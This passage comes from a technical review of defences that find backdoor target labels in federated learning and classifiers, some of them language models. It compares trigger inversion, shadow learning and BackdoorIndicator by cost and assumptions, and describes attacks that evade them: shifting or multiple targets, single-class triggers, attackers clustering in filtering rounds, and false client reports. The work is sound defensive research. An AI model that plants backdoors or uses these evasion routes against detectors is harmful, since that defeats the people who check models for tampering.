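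This makes the search slow as well as unreliable. The defender builds a trigger word by word, keeping the best candidates at each step and trying to add another word to each. It would have to keep at least 830 words at the first step to avoid losing "seriously".

Li and colleagues penalise words that move the model's internal representation of a review towards those of genuinely positive reviews. "Effective" does this, but the trigger, "seriously", changes the answer in a different way. With the penalty, "seriously" rose to second place, and the defender needed to keep only 20 candidates.

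They also tested the method on a larger model that sorted questions into seven topics. They counted a detection as correct only if it named the right target class, so the results measure how well the search finds the label. A fast version of the method identified the target in 35 of 40 backdoored models and wrongly flagged two of ten clean ones. A slower version identified it in 38 and wrongly flagged one. Without the penalty, the slower version found none of the 40 targets and flagged all ten clean models.

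The method can fail when the trigger consists of natural features. When Li and colleagues used "fabulous magnificent" as the trigger for "positive", both versions missed the backdoor in all ten models. But the attack was less well hidden, because other positive words often activated it.

### Running times in newer work

Newer methods shorten each search, but most still run one for every label. For a small language model with two classes, the fast version of CSO-LLM, which is enough to identify the target label, took 20 minutes on one A100 data-centre graphics processor. The slow version, which also recovers the words of the trigger, took 1,400 minutes, or about 23 hours. Five other methods took between 8 and 75 minutes.

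If T is the time needed to test every single token once, and the defender keeps 20 candidates, the slow version takes about

L · T · (1 + 20 · (2 + 3)) = 101 · L · T

for triggers of up to three tokens. The numbers 2 and 3 reflect the positions where each new token could go. The time is proportional to the number of classes, as it is for the fast version. At ten minutes per class, the fast version would take almost a year to go through the 50,000 possible words of a next-word predictor.

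The method also needs tuning. To choose the strength of the penalty, Li and colleagues make ten clean and ten backdoored copies of the model and run the fast version on each. At 20 minutes per run, testing one strength would take nearly seven hours.

*CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) shortens the search for backdoors in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It uses 1,000 unrelated images and only 32 optimisation steps per label. The method limits how much each pixel can change and measures how well the best change works, rather than looking for the smallest trigger. A label stands out if the change works on many images and the search succeeds easily. The method correctly classified 47 of 50 models as clean or backdoored.

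The experiment searched 50 labels per model in 1,600 steps, and those labels always included the real target. Searching all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take 32,000 steps. The results show that short searches can work, but not that a defender could narrow 1,000 labels to 50 without losing the target.

*Isolate Trigger* (2025) describes a method that does not start by going through the classes. A quick first check picks out suspicious samples, and a slower reconstruction runs only on those. The next table gives the time per sample in seconds.

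| Dataset | Neural Cleanse | Quick check | Slower reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 2.32 | 0.14 | 2.51 |
| Traffic signs | 74.84 | 0.27 | 22.12 |
| Faces | 249.69 | 0.53 | 541.26 |

The quick check saves the most time when there are many classes, but on face images the reconstruction takes over twice as long as Neural Cleanse, so the saving depends on the check flagging few samples. Neural Cleanse took 32 times as long on the traffic-sign dataset as on MNIST, although the traffic-sign dataset has only about four times as many classes, presumably because its images and networks were also larger.

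When the set of possible labels is open-ended, a defender can search a representative list instead. *InverTune* (2025) uses the 1,000 ImageNet classes to look for the target in models that can match an image with any text. The reasoning is that a target outside the list is probably similar to a class on it. A representative list of 1,000 words would reduce the search for a next-word predictor by 98%, but it is unclear whether a backdoor for one word would show up in the search for a related word.

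### One planted task for all labels

In BackdoorIndicator, the server trains one task per round for all labels and then tests it on each client's model. With n clients, D indicator images and S training steps, the extra work per round is

S training steps + n · D image classifications

With ten clients and 800 images, the server performs 8,000 classifications per round. The training adds little computation because ten steps are enough. Each client still trains and sends one model, so clients have no extra work or traffic.

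The number of labels affects how many images the server needs, although it doesn't appear in this formula. Li and Dai used 800 images for both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which left about eight per label for CIFAR-100. After they lowered the threshold from 95% to 85%, the defence still detected 85.2% of malicious updates, rejected 15.8% of honest ones and held the attack success rate (ASR) to 7.3%. They explain that honest training erases the planted task more quickly when there are more labels, so fewer images per label are enough.

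This has a limit because a label without any images can't be tested. At eight images per label, 1,000 labels would need 8,000 images, and a server with 50 clients would classify 400,000 images per round. This takes far less computation than training 1,000 candidate models, and the server does all of it. However, false positives make the inferred label less reliable.

### Costs compared

The next table assumes 50 clients per round, with R at 50 and κ at 0.2. The entries come from the formulas above, except for the K-Arm result on ImageNet. A search means one full optimisation for one label or pair of labels.

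| Method | Who does the extra work | Extra work | 10 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow learning, as published | Clients | L models for R rounds, then ⌈κL⌉ | 10 models, then 2 | 1,000 models, then 200 |
| Shadow learning, scoring first (untested) | Clients | ⌈κL⌉ models | 2 models | 200 models |
| Trigger inversion on the averaged model, all-source | Server | L searches per scan | 10 searches | 1,000 searches |
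| Trigger inversion on the averaged model, source-specific | Server | L(L − 1) searches per scan | 90 searches | 999,000 searches |
| Trigger inversion on every client's model, all-source | Server | n · L searches per scan | 500 searches | 50,000 searches |
| K-Arm with pre-screening, all-source | Server | Partial searches for labels that pass the check | At most 10 labels | About 20 labels on ImageNet |
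| BackdoorIndicator | Server | One planted task and n tests per round | 1 task, 50 tests | 1 task, 50 tests, more images |

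## Checking the assumptions, starting with a single fixed target

Each method of finding the target label relies on assumptions about the attacker, the clients and the task. The next table compares three methods. Trigger inversion here means searching the averaged model for an unusually small trigger, as in Neural Cleanse.

| Assumption | Shadow learning | Trigger inversion | BackdoorIndicator |
|---|---|---|---|
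| There is one target | Yes, unless the server keeps every label | Most labels must be clean | One target per client |
| The target stays fixed | Yes, once the server has dropped labels | Only during a scan | Only when counting labels over many rounds |
| The trigger works on every class | No, but untested with cover images | Yes, unless the server searches pairs of classes | No |
| The malicious fraction α has a limit | Below half, and the server must estimate it | No upper limit, but a low α may leave the backdoor too weak to find | No |
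| Clients report truthfully | Yes | No | No |
| Honest clients have enough examples of the target class | Yes | Not directly | Not directly |
| The list of labels is short enough to cover | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### A target that changes

Shadow learning averages each label's QUE ratio over R rounds and keeps only the highest-ranked labels, so changing the target during those rounds spreads the evidence over several labels. In the invented example with ten road signs, "yield" had a ratio of 6.2, "no entry" had 3.4 without any attack, and a typical clean label had about 2.5. If the attacker switched from "yield" to "stop" halfway through, both would average about 4.4 and still rank first and second. If the target rotated through five labels other than "no entry", each would average about 3.2, and "no entry" would rank first.

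Changing the target label after the ranking does more damage, because the published algorithm never revises which labels it keeps. If the attacker moves to a dropped label, the backbone learns the new backdoor and nothing checks its predictions. Wang and colleagues kept the target fixed in all their experiments, so they did not measure how quickly this would happen.

If the server repeats the ranking, it should use only recent rounds. Suppose the attacker moves to a clean label after 1,000 rounds and raises that label's ratio from 2.5 to 6.2. With an average over the latest 50 rounds, the label would move ahead of "no entry" after 13 rounds, compared with 322 for an average over all rounds.

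The server would also have to recompute its filters. It chose the directions for each label's filter while that label was clean, and they may not include the direction in which the new attack shows up. It should keep the old target's candidate model for a while, since the old backdoor may remain after the attacker switches targets.

The top label may change from one window to the next because the target isn't fixed, or because there is no attack and random variation decides which label ranks first. A label that suddenly rises and stays high is stronger evidence of a new target.

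The other two methods adapt more easily. Each trigger-inversion scan starts afresh, and a server that uses BackdoorIndicator can limit its count to the labels it inferred in recent rounds.

### Several targets at once

In *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation*, Hao, Hao and colleagues (2025) tested an attack that has a separate trigger for every class, so the attacker can pick the target label when using the model. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate (ASR) was nearly 95% for the strongest of the ten targets, and the rates for the others varied with the share of clients that the attacker controlled. Hao and colleagues report that the attack gets past defences that stop attacks with visible patches.

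Against such an attack, a server that keeps two of ten labels leaves the other eight unprotected. Even a perfect ranking wouldn't help, because the attacker could target any label the server had dropped. The malicious clients' images also keep their correct labels in this attack, so shadow learning's filter would find no stop signs labeled as yield signs.

Having several targets can also weaken the evidence for each one. Suppose 15 of 50 clients are malicious and the filter flags 22 clients as suspected, including all 15. In this invented example, a malicious client has a QUE score of 16 for its target label, any other client in the suspected group scores 2, and clients outside the group score 1. If all 15 target "yield", the ratio of the two groups' mean scores for that label is 11.5. If they split into five groups of three, each with its own target, the ratio for each target is only 3.9.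 A clean label would have a ratio of 2, so the targets would still stand out here, but a naturally uneven label could easily have a higher ratio.

The outlier test in Neural Cleanse fails more abruptly. In the earlier example of trigger inversion, the trigger for "yield" had 15 pixels and the other nine had between 52 and 90. The next table shows the effect of making "stop", "no entry" and "pedestrian crossing" targets one after another, with triggers of 17, 19 and 21 pixels.

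| Number of targets | Anomaly index of "yield" | Targets flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 0 |

With four targets, the typical distance from the median is so large that none of the small triggers counts as unusual. The operator could still notice the problem in the list of sizes, which jumps from 21 pixels to 64. If all ten labels were targets, there would be no gap, and the operator would have to compare the sizes with those from a similar model trained without attackers.

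BackdoorIndicator records only the label with the highest accuracy for each client. This finds several targets if different clients attack different labels. If one client attacks several labels, the server should record every label above the threshold.

There is little evidence on how existing defences cope with such attacks. In *SoK*, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) reviewed 19 studies of backdoor attacks by several cooperating clients and found no defence designed for several coordinated targets. They also note that researchers have rarely compared multi-target attacks with a single-target attack by the same clients, so it is unclear how much the targets interfere with one another. The tests behind Coward suggest that they might, since a second backdoor with a different target made the first fade faster.

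For shadow learning, the best response is to keep every label. The filters work separately, so the method assumes a single target only when the server drops labels. Keeping every label is practical with ten labels, but with 1,000 the server would need a defence that doesn't depend on the label.

### Triggers that work on only one class

In *Sniper Backdoor*, Abad, Paguada and colleagues (2022) tested Neural Cleanse on models with a backdoor planted through a single source class. They used three sets of small greyscale images: digits, letters and clothes. In each set, with both similar and uneven clients, they tried two pairs of classes, such as 0s that the model should classify as 9s. The attacks' ASR reached 99% on digits, 94% on clothes and 96% on letters.

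Neural Cleanse did not identify the target in any setting and mostly produced false positives. Abad and colleagues write that several classes had high anomaly scores, "sometimes even not including the targeted one". This implies that the target was sometimes among these classes but was never singled out, so a defender who trusted the highest score would have protected the wrong label.

They attribute the failure to the fixed source class, since Neural Cleanse looks for one change that works on every class. This is plausible, but they report no comparison with a backdoor planted through all classes. Tang and colleagues found that a backdoor planted through one class often spreads to others, so the source class may not fully explain the failure.

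The attack is also unusual because the server is malicious and gives one client a backdoored model while the others receive clean copies. The result still matters for an honest server, because Neural Cleanse examines a finished model and uses no information about who planted the backdoor.

If trigger inversion flags several labels, or different labels when run on different clean images, the model may have a source-specific backdoor. The server can then search pairs of classes, though this takes more computation. Starting with the most harmful misclassifications, such as "stop" as "yield", would produce useful results sooner.

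Shadow learning doesn't need the trigger to work on every class, because it looks for odd examples within the target class. Wang and colleagues used a single source class in every attack, but they don't describe any cover images, which attackers use to confine a backdoor to the source class. Cover images could make the search harder in two ways. They bring triggered images closer to real images of the target class, as Tang and colleagues found, and they put triggered images into other classes, which might raise the QUE ratios of non-target labels.

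### Attackers who gather while the server is filtering

Shadow learning assumes that α is below half in every round. Wang and colleagues tested an attacker who knows when the server looks for outliers and sends more malicious clients to those rounds. α averaged 30% over 150 rounds with 50 clients each. The server looked for outliers in 30 of those rounds, and sending extra malicious clients to them left fewer for the other 120.

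The ASR stayed below 5% when α was under 40% in the filtering rounds. It rose as α increased towards 60%, then fell at higher values. An attacker who controlled every client in the filtering rounds would have had an α of only 12.5% in the other rounds, too little to exploit the damaged filter.

The threshold helps explain why the defence coped when 40% of clients were attackers. With an assumed α of 30%, the filter sets aside about 22 of 50 clients, which is enough to include all 20 attackers. At 60%, the 30 attackers outnumber the honest clients, so the server's estimate of what is normal may describe the attackers instead.

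This test used a known target label. If the server also had to find the label, the same rounds would determine the filters and contribute to the ranking, so the attacker could affect both.

A server can look for this kind of attack by counting how many clients exceed the fixed threshold in later rounds. If the filter set aside 22 clients in the round when the server computed it but only ten in most later rounds, that first round was probably unusual. The server could also choose the filtering rounds at random and compare filters from several of them. If attackers might control most clients over long periods, there is stronger evidence for FedGame and BackdoorIndicator, which were tested successfully at an α of 80% and 60%, respectively.

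### Too few honest examples

Shadow learning did worst in the test where each honest client kept only one image of the target class, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 74.58%. The ASR was still 33.78% with earlier stopping.

The problem is that α counts clients, while the model learns from images. If each honest client has h images of the target class and each malicious client has ten triggered ones, the triggered share of that class is

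10α / (10α + h(1 − α))

When 15% of clients are malicious (α = 15%), triggered images make up 15% of the target class if each honest client has ten images in that class (h = 10), and 64% if each has one (h = 1). A filter that catches most attackers may still leave too many triggered images. With 50 clients and an assumed α of 15%, the filter sets aside about 11 clients and keeps 39. If one of those 39 is malicious, its images make up 2.6% of the target class when h = 10 and 21% when h = 1.

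The server detected the change in the data and started a new candidate model as designed, but that model had to learn the class from the few images that remained. Wang and colleagues say that malicious clients rarely keep the same data while everyone else's changes. But an attacker chooses its own data and has no reason to change it when other clients' data changes.

One sign of trouble is a drop in the number of clients that send an average for a label. The server can respond by sampling more clients or by stopping the candidate model earlier. If yield signs have become rarer but look the same, another option, though untested, is to keep using the old candidate model, which learned from more honest examples.

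### False reports and disguised images

Shadow learning relies on clients to report truthfully, and Wang and colleagues suggest that trusted hardware could enforce truthful reporting. Without it, a malicious client could send an ordinary-looking average for every label. The filter would accept the client, and the target label's QUE ratio would fall to the level of a clean label.

They did test an attacker who reports truthfully but trains its model to represent triggered images more like real images of the target class. On EMNIST with similar clients and a known target, the defence remained effective. The ASR was at most 1.00% with an α of 15% and 7.02% with an α of 45%, compared with 0.67% and 5.02% for the ordinary attack. They didn't report how this affected the QUE ratio, which could fall enough for the defence to miss the target label even if the filter still worked.

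A server can check the reports against BackdoorIndicator and trigger inversion, which examine the models themselves and so provide evidence that clients can't simply make up. If these methods repeatedly flag "yield" while its QUE ratio looks ordinary, false reports are one possible explanation, and the server should keep treating "yield" as a possible target.

### Labels missing from the list

All three methods need a list of possible targets, and an operator with too many labels may search only some of them. To check whether a partial list is enough, the operator can plant simulated backdoors for labels outside it and see whether the search reacts to a related label on the list. If it doesn't, the operator needs a longer list or a defence that works without one. One such defence is the combination of an outlier filter and fine-tuning that Fenaux and colleagues tested, but it requires most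 clients to be honest and the operator to have a small clean dataset.

### How test settings change the results

A defence may perform very differently from one test to the next, even when its assumptions hold. Dao and colleagues tested the same defences on CIFAR-10 against two versions of a fixed-trigger attack. In the repeated attack, malicious clients sent poisoned updates whenever the server sampled them, over 300 rounds. In the one-round attack, they took part in a single round and scaled up their updates. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR).

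| Defence | Repeated attack | One-round attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 99.4% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 75.8% |
| Median | 59.5% | 49.8% |
| RFA | 81.0% | 23.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 0.8% |
| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 0.0% |

Krum was the best defence in one column and the worst in the other. It selects updates with close neighbours, and scaled updates are far from the honest ones but close to each other, so it tends to pick a malicious one. The other defences limit the effect of extreme values, which works better against a large update than against many small ones. Trimmed mean, for example, discards the highest and lowest values for each weight before averaging.

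Dao and colleagues also obtained much worse results for BackdoorIndicator than Li and Dai did. In the next table, precision is the share of rejected clients that were malicious, and recall is the share of malicious clients that the server rejected. Both cover only rounds with at least one attacker. The A3FL and IBA attacks adjust their triggers to the model.

| Attack | Precision | Recall | ASR |
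|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger | 10.7% | 66.6% | 81.6% |
| Trigger split among clients | 13.7% | 100.0% | 2.1% |
| Edge-case images | 13.6% | 99.2% | 24.4% |
| A3FL | 12.9% | 93.5% | 17.2% |
| IBA | 13.5% | 99.3% | 100.0% |

The high recall is less impressive than it looks, because a server that rejected every client would have a recall of 100%. Its precision would be about 15%, the expected share of malicious clients in these rounds, given that attackers controlled ten of the 100 clients and the server sampled ten per round. BackdoorIndicator did no better than that here, whereas Li and Dai's best test detected 99.2% of malicious updates and rejected only 15.0% of honest ones.

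For a server that counts inferred labels, this would mean that nearly nine out of ten votes came from honest clients. If those votes favoured one wrong class, that class could receive more votes than the attacker's target. Operators should therefore measure the false-positive rate on their own system before relying on the count.

Multi-Krum was the best detector in the same comparison, with precision and recall above 80%. But the server was given the exact number of attackers in each round, which a real server would not have.

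IBA's trigger had an ASR of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 before the attackers had poisoned anything, because it exploited features the clean model had already learned. Detecting poisoned clients can't remove that part of the effect, and a candidate model trained only on honest clients might have the same weakness.

Dao and colleagues found that an error in the published A3FL code allowed invalid pixel values, and that the attack became much less effective when they corrected it.

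The mix of data matters as much as the attack. *On the Out-of-Distribution Backdoor Attack for Federated Learning* tested an attack in which unrelated images, such as handwritten digits in a model for animals and vehicles, act as the trigger. With 100 clients, a fifth of them malicious, the ASR was as follows:

| Defence | Similar clients | Uneven clients |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.92% | 100.00% |
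| Multi-Krum | 8.30% | 99.98% |
| FLAME | 10.27% | 99.99% |
| Perfect filter | 10.18% | 4.57% |

A researcher who tested only similar clients would conclude that Multi-Krum and FLAME were as good as a perfect filter. Smaller differences between clients can matter too. RLR, a defence that reverses changes to weights when too few clients agree on them, had an ASR of 0.03% in a 20-client test with mildly uneven data and 99.71% with more uneven data. Shadow learning's search for an unknown label has only one published test, on EMNIST, so its ASR could jump in a similar way on other data.

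Differences in the number of attackers can also distort comparisons between triggers. Many papers report that splitting a trigger among several malicious clients makes an attack stronger than giving one client the whole trigger, but Lian and colleagues point out that the split attack also uses more attackers. In 875 training runs, they compared it with an attack in which the same number of clients all used the complete trigger. Adding attackers raised the ASR by between 7.5 and 83.4 percentage points on average, depending on the setting. When both versions were tuned equally, splitting the trigger changed the ASR by between −16.5 and +18.5 points.

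The position of the trigger pieces affected how well Neural Cleanse could repair a CIFAR-10 model. With the pieces in the corners of the image, the ASR after repair was 58.4% for the split trigger and 35.4% for the complete one, although the split trigger's ASR was only 7.1 points higher before repair. Researchers usually test defences with the pieces close together, so published results may be too optimistic about other layouts.

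These experiments measured repair, and identifying the target label may be easier than repairing the model. Models trained on split triggers responded to their most effective single piece at a median of 86% of the rate for the full trigger, compared with 19% for models trained on the complete trigger. A search for the smallest trigger could therefore identify the target by finding one piece, since every piece leads to the same label.

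Lian and colleagues also examined 15 papers that use the split attack to test a defence or compare attacks. Four didn't state how many clients carried it out, and eight didn't state whether the attackers took part in every round or only when the server sampled them. Without these details, an operator can't tell whether a published ASR applies to a system with a given number of clients and α.
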